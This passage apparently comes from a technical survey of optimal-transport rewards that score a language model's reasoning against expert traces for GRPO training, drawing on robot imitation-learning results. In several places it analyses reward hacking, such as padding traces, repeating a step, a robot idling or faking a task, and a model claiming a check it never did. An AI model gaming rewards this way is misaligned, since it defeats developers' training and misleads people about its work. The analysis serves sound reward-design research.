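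Yokoi and colleagues have evidence that weights matter in practice. They weighted each word by the length of its embedding and used the cosine for the ground cost, so they could shrink the weights of common words without changing any ground cost. This raised the correlation between transport costs and people's ratings of sentence similarity from 0.68 to 0.76 with one set of embeddings and from 0.69 to 0.77 with another. Using length as the weight won't work for many sentence encoders, because their embeddings all have length one.

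The developer can also put more weight on the expert's decisive steps. The model can't change those weights, but it can change weights based on the length of its own steps by writing more.

### Putting the steps in order

The transport cost has no term for position, so it is still 0.283 if the model writes M3, M2, M1 instead of M1, M2, M3. There are three common ways to fix this.

The bluntest is a mask, which forbids matches between steps that are far apart. The second compares short windows of steps instead of single steps. With a window of *k* steps, the ground cost becomes

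$$\hat c_{ij} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{h=0}^{k-1} c_{i+h,\,j+h}$$

so a model step is a good match for an expert step only if the steps that follow also match. (At the end of a trace, the last step stands in for any that are missing.) The third remedy adds a penalty for a difference in position:

$$c'_{ij} = c_{ij} + \kappa\,(s_i - t_j)^2$$

where *s*ᵢ and *t*ⱼ run from 0 at the start of each trace to 1 at its end, and *κ* sets the strength of the penalty. Arase and colleagues use a penalty of this kind to discourage matches between words in distant parts of two sentences.

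Here is what each remedy does to the worked example:

| | M1, M2, M3 | M3, M2, M1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transport | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| Position penalty, *κ* = 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.400 |
| Windows of two steps | 0.342 | 0.442 |
| Mask, positions at most half a trace apart | 0.350 | 0.617 |

All three raise the transport cost of the reversed trace, and the mask more than doubles it. They also raise the cost of the trace in the right order, because three steps don't line up neatly with two. The reversed trace probably doesn't deserve a penalty here, since a doctor can rule out the drug and the copper in either order. The penalty makes more sense in a proof, where a step may depend on the result before it.

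### Temporal Optimal Transport

The best evidence that order can matter comes from robotics. Fu and colleagues' method, Temporal Optimal Transport, combines windows with a mask. A robot arm had to complete nine simulated tasks, such as opening a door or lifting a basketball above a hoop, with two video demonstrations of each task and no reward for success. After each attempt, the program found the transport plan between the attempt's frames and the expert's, and each frame's reward was the negative of its share of the transport cost. The windows covered three frames, and the mask allowed matches up to ten frames apart in attempts of 125 or 175 frames.

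The table gives success rates in per cent. The "adaptive" method, an earlier one, uses plain transport but changes how much future rewards count as the robot makes progress.

| Task | Plain transport | Adaptive | Temporal Optimal Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 76.6 | 42.2 | 94.4 |
| Push a bottle with a stick | 48.8 | 20.0 | 97.6 |
| Push a cylinder | 7.0 | 17.2 | 8.4 |
| Average of all nine | 35.5 | 35.9 | 61.1 |

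The order of steps matters in the stick task because the arm must pick up the stick before it can push anything. Across training runs, the success rate had a standard deviation of 41.5 points with plain transport and 2.6 points with the temporal version.

Fu and colleagues also removed the windows and the mask one at a time, and success fell each time. The mask mattered more for opening the door, and the windows for the stick. Medium-sized windows and masks worked best. A very wide mask is no different from plain transport, and long windows bring in frames that have little to do with the current one. Windows also average out errors in the ground costs, so some of the gain may be unrelated to order.

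The method assumes that the robot and the expert move at about the same speed. When Fu and colleagues sped up the basketball demonstration, success fell from 94.4% at normal speed to 91.8% at double speed, 77.2% at triple and 43.8% at quadruple. In *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a harder case, in which the first fifth of each demonstration ran at normal speed and the rest ran five to ten times faster. Over ten tasks, plain transport reached 4% of the expert's score on average, and Temporal Optimal Transport reached 11%.

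An expert may cover in one line of reasoning what takes the model twenty, so a mask that counts steps would be useless. Measuring position as a fraction of the whole trace helps if the model is wordier than the expert throughout, but not if it is wordier only in the difficult parts.

*SALA* uses an older technique, dynamic time warping, which matches two sequences in order and handles changes of pace by letting one item match as many items as necessary. But Huey and colleagues show that a learner can score well on it by waiting at an early stage and rushing through the rest in the last few frames. In their experiment, a learner trained with it reached only 1% of the expert's score, compared with 50% for ORCA, the method they propose. ORCA estimates the probability that the learner has passed through all the expert's frames in the right order, at any speed. It multiplies the probabilities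 for the individual frames, so a single expert step that the model never writes can make the whole score very low.

### Steps with no counterpart

Experts leave out what is obvious to them. Tan and colleagues note that even a detailed human solution omits the thinking that leads from one step to the next. A model's trace often includes that thinking, along with arithmetic, checks and abandoned ideas, and plain optimal transport has to assign the weight of every such step to something in the expert's solution. Unmatched material is common even when comparing single sentences. In one dataset that Arase and colleagues used, 63.8% of words had no counterpart in the paired sentence.

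Partial transport moves only a fraction *s* of the weight:

$$\min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,c_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j P_{ij} \le a_i, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} \le b_j, \quad \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} = s$$

In the worked example with *s* = 2/3, M1 goes to E1, M2 goes to E2, and M3 stays where it is. The transport cost falls from 0.283 to 0.10. Part of the fall comes from moving less weight, but the cost per unit moved also falls, from 0.283 to 0.15.

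The lowest-cost plan leaves out whatever matches worst, so it would drop M3 whether M3 were a harmless remark or a serious mistake. That seems fair for a harmless remark, but it means a model could make errors in up to a third of its trace without penalty. Partial transport also lets some of the expert's steps go unmatched. With *s* = 1/2, the trace that only repeats M1 can send all its required mass to E1 at a transport cost of 0.05, compared with 0.067 for the three-step trace, so the repetitive trace again scores better even though it never mentions the drug.

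*OTTAWA* (2024), a paper on finding errors in machine translation, adds the practical objection that finding a good value for the fraction takes a lot of searching. A single fraction is also unlikely to suit every rollout, since one may contain two unnecessary steps and another forty.

Unbalanced transport has no fixed fraction. It lets the row and column totals of the plan differ from the weights, at a price:

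$$\min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,c_{ij} + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{row totals} \,\|\, a) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{column totals} \,\|\, b)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, extended to weights whose totals aren't 1. Large values of *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ bring back ordinary transport. Setting *λ*₂ to zero isolates the effect of *λ*₁. A model step whose best match has ground cost *c* then sends out a fraction exp(−*c*/*λ*₁) of its weight. With *λ*₁ = 0.5, M1 sends 82% and M3 sends 37%, so the weight sent falls gradually as matches get worse. The step's total cost per unit of weight never exceeds *λ*₁, so once a match is bad enough, a worse one adds little to the total.

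Arase and colleagues compared ordinary, partial and unbalanced transport for matching words and found that the best choice depended on how many words had no counterpart.

For expert traces, it makes sense to treat the two sides differently. If experts skip steps, the model's extra steps should add little to the transport cost, but the model should still have to cover everything the expert wrote. A developer can get this by making *λ*₁ small and *λ*₂ large. In the extreme case, each expert step takes its full weight from the nearest model step. The three-step trace then has a cost of 0.15, and the trace that repeats M1 still has a cost of 0.45. But the model could then add any steps, even false ones, without raising the cost, so a developer who loosens the constraints this far needs some other check on the extra steps.

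### Comparing the structure of two proofs

Two proofs can contain the same statements and connect them differently. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance compares connections instead of statements. It needs a table *D* of the relations between each pair of steps in the model's trace, and a table *E* of the relations between each pair in the expert's. The quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'} \left| D_{ii'} - E_{jj'} \right|^p P_{ij}\,P_{i'j'}$$

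with the usual constraints on *P*. The sum is small when pairs of related model steps match pairs of expert steps with the same relation. It needs no ground cost between the two traces, so, as Zhu and colleagues explain, it can compare things that have no common space, such as two robots with different bodies.

The Gromov-Wasserstein distance compares only the structure of two traces, which is a weakness for reasoning because a sound proof and a nonsensical one with the same structure are at distance zero. The fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance also includes the ordinary transport cost, which compares meaning, and gives weight 1 − *α* to meaning and *α* to structure.

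Suppose an expert proves two separate lemmas and combines them into a conclusion. The relation between two steps is 1 if the second uses the first, and 0 otherwise. A model writes the same three statements, but derives the second lemma from the first and the conclusion from the second lemma alone. Plain transport compares only the statements, so its cost is zero. If each statement is matched to its copy, two of the nine entries in the relation tables differ, so the structural term is 2/9. Now suppose a proof keeps the expert's links but also makes the first lemma rely on the conclusion, which is circular. Comparing the steps separately could not detect this error, but the structural term would be 1/9, because only one entry differs.

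The relations between steps need a direction. If the table records only how far apart two steps are in the text, reversing a trace leaves every entry the same, and even the fused distance between the original and reversed traces is zero. Someone also has to work out which step uses which, and Tan and colleagues note that traces rarely come with an explicit graph of these dependencies.

Yu and colleagues use the simpler kind of table, with distances between tokens in the text. They had GPT-5-Sol sort the tokens of a model's own rollouts into stages of reasoning, then tested how well transport plans could predict the stages in a rollout they had left out. The fused distance did better than either meaning or structure alone. But the exact calculation is slow, so they assume that the first tokens of the two texts match and that the last tokens do too. The structural term then becomes a penalty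 for a difference in position, like the one in the table of remedies, so it now penalizes a reversed trace.

### More than one expert

Many problems have several good solutions. The AIME solutions that Tan and colleagues collected include more than one method for each problem. A developer with several expert references can use the distance to the nearest one, average the distances, or combine the references into one.

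The combined reference is usually a barycentre, the transport version of an average. It is the collection of weighted points *η* that minimises

$$\sum_k w_k\, W_p^p(\eta, \mu_k)$$

where *μ*ₖ is the *k*-th expert's trace and *w*ₖ is its share of the total. Suppose two experts each write one step, with embeddings at 0 and 1 on a line, and the ground cost is the squared distance. The barycentre is a step at 0.5. The table compares a rollout that copies the first expert with a rollout that lies halfway between the two:

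| | Nearest expert | Average over experts | Barycentre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first expert | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Halfway between them | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Only the nearest-expert rule rewards the copy more than the halfway point. If one expert used algebra and the other used geometry, the halfway point is probably a vague remark that proves nothing, and the other two rules would train the model to write it. For traces with one step, those two rules differ by a constant (0.25 here), which GRPO subtracts out, so training would be the same with either.

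A barycentre is more useful when the experts take the same approach and differ in wording and small details, because it smooths out their individual habits. Zhu and colleagues describe a method for training control systems that in effect compares each attempt with a barycentre. Their method was more stable than pooling all the experts' material into one large reference, and did better when the demonstrations were diverse. Pooling has a drawback for proofs, since the model would have to cover both the algebra and the geometry.

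Fu and colleagues used the nearer of their two demonstrations and found that the robot did better with more demonstrations. Bobrin and colleagues say they take the highest reward across experts, but their pseudocode takes the lowest, which would give an attempt a high reward only if it resembled every expert.

The nearest-expert rule looks like the right default for reasoning. It partly solves the problem that Zheng and colleagues found, in which correct solutions scored poorly because they used a different method from the reference. But it helps only if one of the experts used the same method as the model, and each added reference is another trace that a bad rollout might resemble.

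## How does the distance become a reward?

Once the developer has made these choices, each rollout has a transport cost, and the simplest transport reward is the negative of that cost. This is enough for GRPO, which uses one number per rollout. But the transport plan also shows how much each step contributes to the cost, and researchers who train simulated robots use this to reward individual steps. They work on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations without any reward from the task itself. The robot's equivalent of a reasoning trace is a trajectory, the series of states it passes through. A state might be a list of joint angles and speeds, or a video frame.

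### A reward for each step

The standard recipe first finds the best plan *P*\* between the learner's trajectory and the expert's. It then gives learner step *i* the reward

$$r_i = -\sum_j P^*_{ij}\, c_{ij}$$

which is minus that step's share of the transport cost. The rewards for all the steps add up to minus the whole cost.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, call their version Optimal Transport Reward labelling. They use the cosine ground cost, find the plan with the Sinkhorn algorithm, and then rescale each reward with an exponential. In one of their settings the rescaled reward is 5 exp(*n* *r*ᵢ), where *n* is the number of steps in the learner's trajectory. Here is the recipe applied to the exact plan for the psychosis example:

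| | Share of the cost | Reward | Rescaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (copper) | 0.033 | −0.033 | 4.52 |
| M2 (tacrolimus) | 0.067 | −0.067 | 4.09 |
| M3 (timing) | 0.183 | −0.183 | 2.88 |

Each step has a weight of 1/*n*, so multiplying by *n* recovers the average ground cost of the step's matches, which is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.55 for the three steps here. Without this multiplication, every step of a thousand-step trajectory would have a reward close to zero. The exponential then puts the rewards between 0 and 5, with 5 for a perfect match.

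Rescaling never changes which step in a trace has the highest reward, but it can change which trace has the highest total. If the model drops M3 and writes only M1 and M2, the transport cost falls from 0.283 to 0.15, so the shorter trace is closer to the expert's. But its rescaled total is 8.62, compared with 11.50 for the longer trace, because every extra step adds a positive amount. A model trained on the total could raise its reward by adding unnecessary steps.

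In robotics, this bonus for length is often useful. Many simulated walking tasks end when the robot falls over, so a positive reward for every step teaches it to stay upright. Papagiannis and Li (2020), in *Imitation Learning with Sinkhorn Distances*, shift their rewards above zero for this reason. For reasoning, the developer should average the rescaled rewards instead, which gives 4.31 for the shorter trace and 3.83 for the longer one.

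A steep exponential can reverse a ranking even when the traces are equally long. Suppose one trace has two steps with average ground costs of 0 and 0.5, and another has two steps at 0.2 each. The second has the lower transport cost, 0.20 against 0.25, and 5 exp(*n* *r*) also ranks it higher. With 5 exp(5*n* *r*), the first trace ranks higher, with a total of 5.41 against 3.68. The steeper function gives a large reward to a near-perfect step but hardly distinguishes a poor step from a terrible one.

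### One score per trace or one per step

Rescaling matters less when GRPO uses one score per rollout. A decreasing function of the whole transport cost keeps the rollouts in the same order, and multiplying the scores by 5 has no effect because GRPO divides by their standard deviation. For example, in a group of three rollouts, the one with only M1 and M2 has a transport cost of 0.15, the three-step trace has a cost of 0.283, and the one with M1 written three times has a cost of 0.45.

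| Reward | M1, M2 | M1, M2, M3 | M1, M1, M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the cost | +1.18 | +0.09 | −1.27 |
| exp(−cost) | +1.21 | +0.03 | −1.24 |
| exp(−5 × cost) | +1.31 | −0.20 | −1.11 |

Only the steep exponential noticeably changes these advantages. Training with it makes the middle rollout slightly less likely instead of slightly more likely.

A single score gives every word in a rollout the same advantage, so the remark about timing gets as much credit as the copper step. With a reward for each step, training could make the remark less likely and keep the rest.

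But a step's reward depends on the rest of the trace. M1 gets a reward of 4.52 in the three-step trace. When the model writes M1 three times, half of the weight has to go to the tacrolimus step, and M1's average reward drops to 3.19. M1 itself is fine, but the trace is poor because it never mentions the drug. A missing step has no row in the plan, so leaving it out lowers the rewards of the steps the model did write.

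An exact solver makes this worse because several plans tie for the lowest cost here. It may send one copy of M1 entirely to the copper step, another entirely to the tacrolimus step, and split the third, so that three identical sentences earn 4.52, 2.25 and 3.19. The smoothed plan from the Sinkhorn algorithm is unique and matches identical steps in the same way, so each copy earns 3.19. Smoothing is therefore more attractive for rewarding steps than for scoring whole traces.

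Papagiannis and Li warn that training may be difficult when the same action can earn very different rewards in different trajectories. Reusing old attempts causes a related problem, because rewards computed from an earlier policy's trajectories no longer match the current policy's distance from the expert (*Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport*, 2023). GRPO mostly avoids this problem because it scores fresh rollouts for each round of training.

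### Matching before the trajectory ends

The best plan depends on the whole trajectory, so a robot must finish an attempt before receiving any reward. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) replaces the best plan with a greedy one, which can reward each step immediately. Each expert step has a fixed capacity, and the greedy plan matches each new robot step to the nearest expert steps with capacity left.

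In the worked example, greedy matching finds the best plan if the model writes M1, M2, M3. If the model writes M3, an idle remark, first, M3 takes up two thirds of the capacity of the tacrolimus step. M2, though a good step, then has to send half of its weight to the copper step, which raises its share of the cost from 0.067 to 0.15. The total rises from 0.283 to 0.35. The greedy cost is never lower than the true cost, and Dadashi and colleagues found that the two stayed close during training.

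The experiments compared greedy matching with Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which trains a classifier to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's, on six simulated movement tasks. Greedy matching reached a better final score on four tasks, a similar score on one and a worse score on one. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, the learner was given one demonstration with only every twentieth step kept. It averaged over 7,000 points, which means it could run. Other researchers had counted 5,000 as success, but a body that merely stands can reach that.

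Dadashi and colleagues also removed the capacity limits, so that any number of learner steps could be matched to the same expert step. This is nearest matching, which lets a model repeat M1 without penalty. Performance fell significantly on three of the six tasks.

A language model's rollout is complete before GRPO uses it, so there is little reason to accept the errors of greedy matching there.

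### Learning the ground cost

Papagiannis and Li's method, Sinkhorn Imitation Learning, keeps the Sinkhorn plan but learns the ground cost. A small neural network turns each state and action into a list of numbers, and the ground cost is one minus the cosine similarity between the learner's list and the expert's. Training alternates between adjusting the network to raise the transport cost between the learner and the expert and adjusting the policy to lower it. Raising the cost trains the network to pick out whatever the learner still does differently.

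They also trained with a fixed cosine cost on the raw states and actions. The table gives the score from each task's own reward, which the learner never saw:

| Task and number of demonstrations | Expert | Learned cost | Fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2 | 3,355 | 3,377 | 265 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 | 4,727 | 4,665 | −1,644 |
| Ant, 2 | 5,063 | 4,982 | 1,482 |
| Humanoid, 16 | 6,303 | 6,380 | 505 |

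In the Hopper test, the learner with the fixed cost had a final transport cost of 0.036, lower than any method in the main comparison, but scored only 265. The 0.036 figure may be a fluke, since the transport cost was above 0.5 with more demonstrations. If it is right, the learner got very close to the expert by the chosen measure while failing at the task.

For text, a learned cost would lose much of what makes transport attractive. It would be another kind of trained judge, and it could learn to tell the model from the expert by style, as Fanconi and colleagues warn about judges in general. The meaning of a given score would also change during training.

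### Results with recorded data

A fixed cosine cost did much better when Luo and colleagues used it on D4RL, a collection of recorded robot episodes of mixed quality. For each dataset, they picked the best episode as the expert's, deleted all the original rewards, and gave every other episode new rewards based on its transport plan. An offline algorithm, which learns from recordings without trying anything out, then trained a policy on the labelled data.

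An expert scores about 100 on each dataset. Over nine datasets of simulated walking and running, the total was 685.5 with transport rewards from one demonstration and 692.4 with the true rewards. With ten demonstrations, the transport total rose to 694.3. A competing method that learned a reward by contrasting expert episodes with others reached 588.5, and copying all the recorded behaviour reached 466.7. On six datasets in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze, the total was 384 with transport rewards and 378 with the true rewards.

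These are strong results, but one of Luo and colleagues' own tests suggests that the best plan contributed little to them. They replaced it with a uniform plan, which spreads each step evenly over all the expert's steps. The Sinkhorn algorithm produces this plan when smoothing is unlimited. The resulting measure is crude, and in the psychosis example it ranks the repetitive trace above the better one. With recorded data, however, it did nearly as well as the best plan. The scores on the nine datasets add up to 661, and most of the drop comes from a single dataset.

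### When the early steps must come first

The recipe does worse on tasks where later steps depend on earlier ones. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, trained a robot arm to pick up a basketball and drop it into a basket. The arm soon learned to grasp the ball when they gave it only the first part of the demonstration, but when they gave it the whole thing, it swept the ball out of view and moved its empty gripper to the basket.

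This happens because an empty gripper moving to the basket looks much like the expert's gripper carrying the ball, so most of the later frames match well and earn a high reward. The arm sometimes lifted the ball while exploring, but it soon dropped it or failed to carry it across. Those attempts earned more in the early frames but much less in the later ones, so training made the arm less likely to lift the ball.

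Liu and colleagues changed how much later rewards count. Reinforcement learning for control usually multiplies a reward *t* steps in the future by *γ*ᵗ, where *γ* is a number below 1 called the discount factor. Their method, Automatic Discount Scheduling, estimates the number of steps *k* that the robot can already follow and sets

$$\gamma = 0.2^{1/k}$$

so that a reward *k* steps ahead counts a fifth as much as an immediate one. With *k* = 10 the discount factor is 0.85, and with *k* = 100 it is 0.98. To estimate *k*, the program finds the expert frame nearest to each of the robot's frames and checks how far these matches move forward through the demonstration. It raises *k* when the robot's progress is nearly as orderly as one expert demonstration compared with another.

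The test covered nine tasks with ten demonstrations each. Automatic Discount Scheduling had the highest final success rate on seven tasks, and learned faster than plain transport and two other imitation methods on eight. It also did better than plain transport with any of four fixed discount factors. But in Fu and colleagues' comparison, where it is called the "adaptive" method, it did hardly better than plain transport on average. That comparison used a partly different set of tasks and only two demonstrations, which leaves only one pair for judging what orderly progress looks like.

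GRPO with one score per trace has no discount factor to adjust. The nearest equivalent would be to score only the opening steps at first and extend the comparison as the model improves. Liu and colleagues tried this with the robot by shortening the demonstrations, and it beat plain optimal transport but not their own method.

Reasoning can fail in the same way as the basketball task. A model could skip ruling out other causes and still write a final paragraph that closely matches the clinicians' conclusion.

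### Which parts of the recipe are necessary

Dong, Omori and Ross (2026), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, tested whether the transport plan is needed at all. They compared plain transport and Temporal Optimal Transport with two simpler rules:

- Nearest matching rewards each step by its distance to the closest expert step, wherever that is.
- Segment matching cuts the expert's trajectory into as many consecutive segments as the learner has steps, and compares each step only with its own segment.

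All four used the cosine cost and an exponential rescaling. When Luo and colleagues changed both constants in the rescaling from 5 to 1, the total score on the nine movement datasets fell from 694 to 646, and they concluded that the method is not sensitive to the choice. Dong and colleagues call the same result a clear drop on every dataset, which fits the numbers better, although some of the drops are small. They kept the constants at 5 for transport so as not to put it at a disadvantage.

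These are the total scores on recorded data. The last row uses ReBRAC, a stronger learning algorithm, with settings tuned for each reward.

| Datasets | Plain transport | Temporal transport | Segment matching | Nearest matching | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement (9) | 662 | 695 | 709 | 679 | 709 |
| Robot hand (8) | 137 | 140 | 134 | 129 | 148 |
| Maze (6) | 385 | 383 | 384 | 404 | 390 |
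| Movement, ReBRAC | 752 | 759 | 759 | 758 | 796 |

Nearest matching beat plain transport on movement and had the best score in the maze. With ReBRAC, the four rewards were nearly tied, and all fell short of the true reward. With TD3+BC, a weaker algorithm, the two transport methods did better on movement, scoring 631 and 647 against about 600 for the simpler rules. Still, a developer with recorded data and a good learning algorithm seems to gain little from solving the transport problem.

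Dong and colleagues also prove a bound on how much closer to the expert a policy can get with transport rewards than with nearest matching. They argue that the gap should be small when the recorded data are mostly poor or mostly good, or when the learning algorithm is strong. The bound assumes a fixed dataset and applies to closeness to the expert, not success at the task.

The picture changed when the robot had to learn from its own attempts. Dong and colleagues repeated Fu and colleagues' nine robot-arm tasks with two demonstrations each. The average success rates were:

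| Reward | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nearest matching | 0 |
| Plain transport | 43.5 |
| Segment matching | 45.9 |
| Segment matching, rewards smoothed over time | 48.8 |
| Temporal transport | 50.0 |

Nearest matching failed on every task. A robot that never leaves its starting position is always close to the expert's first frame, so it can collect high rewards for doing nothing. This matters less with recorded data, because the learner can't add its own attempts to the dataset.

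Dong and colleagues conclude that a reward must respect the order of the steps when the robot learns from its own attempts, but coverage is a likelier explanation for their results. Plain transport ignores order completely and still succeeded 43.5% of the time, so order can't be what separates it from nearest matching. Plain transport does enforce coverage, because it requires every expert step to receive its full weight. Segment matching enforces coverage too, because each new step is compared with a new part of the demonstration. In the psychosis example, the trace that repeats M1 has an average cost of 0.10 under nearest matching and 0.57 under segment matching.

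Taking order into account improved on plain transport by only 6.5 percentage points here, whereas Fu and colleagues found a gain of more than 25 points on the same tasks. Dong and colleagues had to record new demonstrations for seven of the nine tasks and warn that some were poor, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the case for using order is weaker than Fu and colleagues' results alone suggested.

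Order helped more when there were many demonstrations. Dong and colleagues increased the number from one to twenty on the recorded data, and for each episode kept the rewards from whichever demonstration gave the highest total. Performance declined with plain transport and nearest matching, but not with the two ordered methods. With more demonstrations, a state is more likely to resemble some expert state from the wrong stage of the task. The nearest-expert rule for reasoning traces has the same risk.

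### What carries over to text

GRPO trains on the model's own rollouts, so the results for the robot that learns from its own attempts are the better guide. For that robot, coverage made the difference between complete failure and moderate success. Coverage probably matters for a language model too, since it can repeat a sentence at least as easily as a robot can stand still. Segment matching would be a poor substitute for transport because it assumes that the learner and the expert move at the same pace, and a model may be far wordier than the expert.

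Dong and colleagues report one case with twenty demonstrations in which labelling the data took 48 minutes and training took 20. The time needed to compute the plan matters much less for text, because a reasoning trace may have thirty steps, while a robot episode can have a thousand.

Length is a bigger problem for text than for the robot-arm tasks. Those tasks all last for a fixed number of steps, so the arm can't collect more reward by taking longer. A language model controls the length of its output, so a positive reward for every step would train it to write more.

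Most of these experiments used one or a few demonstrations for thousands of attempts at the same task. Reasoning requires a new expert reference for almost every problem, because the clinicians' account of the psychosis case doesn't help score a proof. The developer also wants the model to improve on problems that have no reference at all, and the control results provide little evidence about whether it would. In the closest test, by Dadashi and colleagues, a robot hand learned from 25 human demonstrations to open a door whose position changed each time.

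The most important difference between a robot and a language model is that a robot can only reach a state by passing through the states before it. A ball in the basket had to be put there, so a state that truly matches the expert's is good evidence that the robot did the task. The basketball arm could appear to match the expert without doing the task only because images of an empty gripper and a full one were so similar. A language model can write "the tacrolimus level had not risen" at any point, whether or not it has checked the level.

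## How is the reward combined with answer correctness?

When a problem has a checkable answer, each rollout gets two scores, one for whether the answer is right and one for how close the reasoning is to the expert's. GRPO needs a single number, and the simplest way to get one is to add the scores. If *c* is correctness (1 or 0), *s* is similarity (taken here as one minus the transport cost), and *w* is the weight on similarity, the additive reward is *c* + *ws*. The alternative is a correctness gate, which rewards reasoning only when the answer is right and gives *c*(1 + *ws*).

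The two rewards treat wrong answers very differently:

| Rollout | Answer | Transport cost | Similarity | Added, *w* = 1 | Added, *w* = 5 | Gated, *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.28 | 0.72 | 1.72 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 2 | right | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.55 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0 |

Rollout 3 is wrong but closest to the expert's trace. It might follow the clinicians step by step and then name the wrong illness. Its similarity is 0.25 higher than rollout 2's, so under the additive reward it scores higher than rollout 2 once *w* exceeds 4. GRPO compares each rollout with the group's average, and rollout 3's reward is above that average once *w* exceeds about 2.7. Above that weight, training makes rollout 3 more likely under the additive reward, whereas the gate prevents this at any weight.

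Few developers would choose a weight of 4, and with a weight below 1 a wrong answer can never score higher than a right one. Some methods therefore don't use a gate. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier method that combines the average step score with correctness, and *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026) uses separate rewards for the format, the answer and the similarity to reference reasoning.

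But giving similarity a small weight doesn't help when every rollout in a group is wrong. All the rollouts then have the same correctness reward, so similarity alone determines the advantages, and training reinforces whichever wrong answer is most like the expert's. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses a gate to avoid a similar problem, since a reward for reasoning quality that also applies to wrong answers could teach a model to write short or fluent wrong answers.

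Giving a reward a small weight may also fail to make it a low priority. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics with one reward for right answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Length was much easier to control than correctness, and halving its weight hardly changed how often the model went over the limit. Giving the length reward only for right answers had a clearer effect. With GRPO, accuracy on AIME problems rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, although it fell by about a point on three of the other four benchmarks. Similarity to an expert could also be an easy reward if a model can pick up the expert's phrases faster than it can learn to solve the problem.

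With the gate, the transport reward can't help on problems that the model never solves. *HaPRL* (2026), a method for training agents that search images, has the same limitation. It multiplies correctness by a score for the search, which lets the model learn from groups in which every answer is right, but not from groups in which every answer is wrong. A strict gate also gives no reward for the correct steps that Xie and colleagues found in wrong solutions.

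### How GRPO magnifies small differences

Suppose all four rollouts are right, with similarities of 0.72, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69. Their advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The weight *w* has no effect on these values because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels it. Lowering *w* from 10 to 0.01 as a precaution therefore doesn't change the update. The tiny constant in the denominator matters only when *w* is extremely small.

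If the last rollout is instead wrong and the reward is gated with *w* = 0.5, the advantages are +0.59, +0.58, +0.57 and −1.73, so differences in similarity barely affect the correct rollouts' advantages. The weight therefore limits the influence of similarity in mixed groups but has no effect when every answer is right. As a model improves, more of its groups are entirely right, so similarity determines more of the training signal.

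A difference of 0.01 could easily be noise from the embeddings. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses the same problem for scores from an unreliable judge. If each score in a group of *G* has an independent random error with standard deviation *σ*, then a rollout's gap from the group's mean has an error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{1 - 1/G}$$

If the four similarities above are the true values and *σ* is 0.01, the first and last rollouts would get an advantage with the wrong sign about 4% of the time, and the middle two about 28% of the time. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related bound on the error in the whole update for a problem. With a fixed amount of noise, the bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so it rises a hundredfold when their standard deviation falls tenfold.

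Rewards of 0 and 1 mostly avoid this. In a group of eight that contains both rewards, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it can change the relative size of updates by at most a factor of 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) makes this calculation and contrasts these rewards with a fractional one, the share of people who named a recommended item. With the fractional reward, an item that one of 40 people named could get the same advantage as one that all 40 named, if nobody named the alternatives. One training run with this reward broke down after about 850 steps. Another, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally, so the breakdown is a worst case.

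### Remedies

One option is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies that division as the difference that matters between GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of problems, which one group with unusually uniform rewards can't shrink much.

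Suppose a batch contains the four rollouts from the first table and a second group of four right answers, and the gated reward has *w* = 0.5. The table gives the highest advantage in the second group, for two sets of similarities:

| | 0.72, 0.71, 0.70, 0.69 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.63 |
| No division | 0.0075 | 0.10 |
| Divide by the batch's standard deviation | 0.013 | 0.17 |

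Under ordinary GRPO, trivial differences in the transport reward count almost as much as large ones. Under either remedy, the large differences count about thirteen times as much as the trivial ones, and *w* again controls how much the transport reward matters. However, even the large differences now have much less influence than correctness has in a mixed group, where advantages are around 1. The developer may want to raise *w* to compensate, since breaking ties between right answers was a main reason for having a transport reward.

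Experiments with these remedies have had mixed results. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on open-ended requests, with continuous scores from a reward model. Removing the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On mathematics with rewards of 0 and 1, removing it made little difference. But when Liu and colleagues removed the division while training a small model to use software tools, the model never learned the required output format, although its tool calls were about as good. The same effect may explain both the gain and the failure, because the division lets a minor reward count when the main reward is tied. This helps if the minor reward is reliable and hurts if it is noise.

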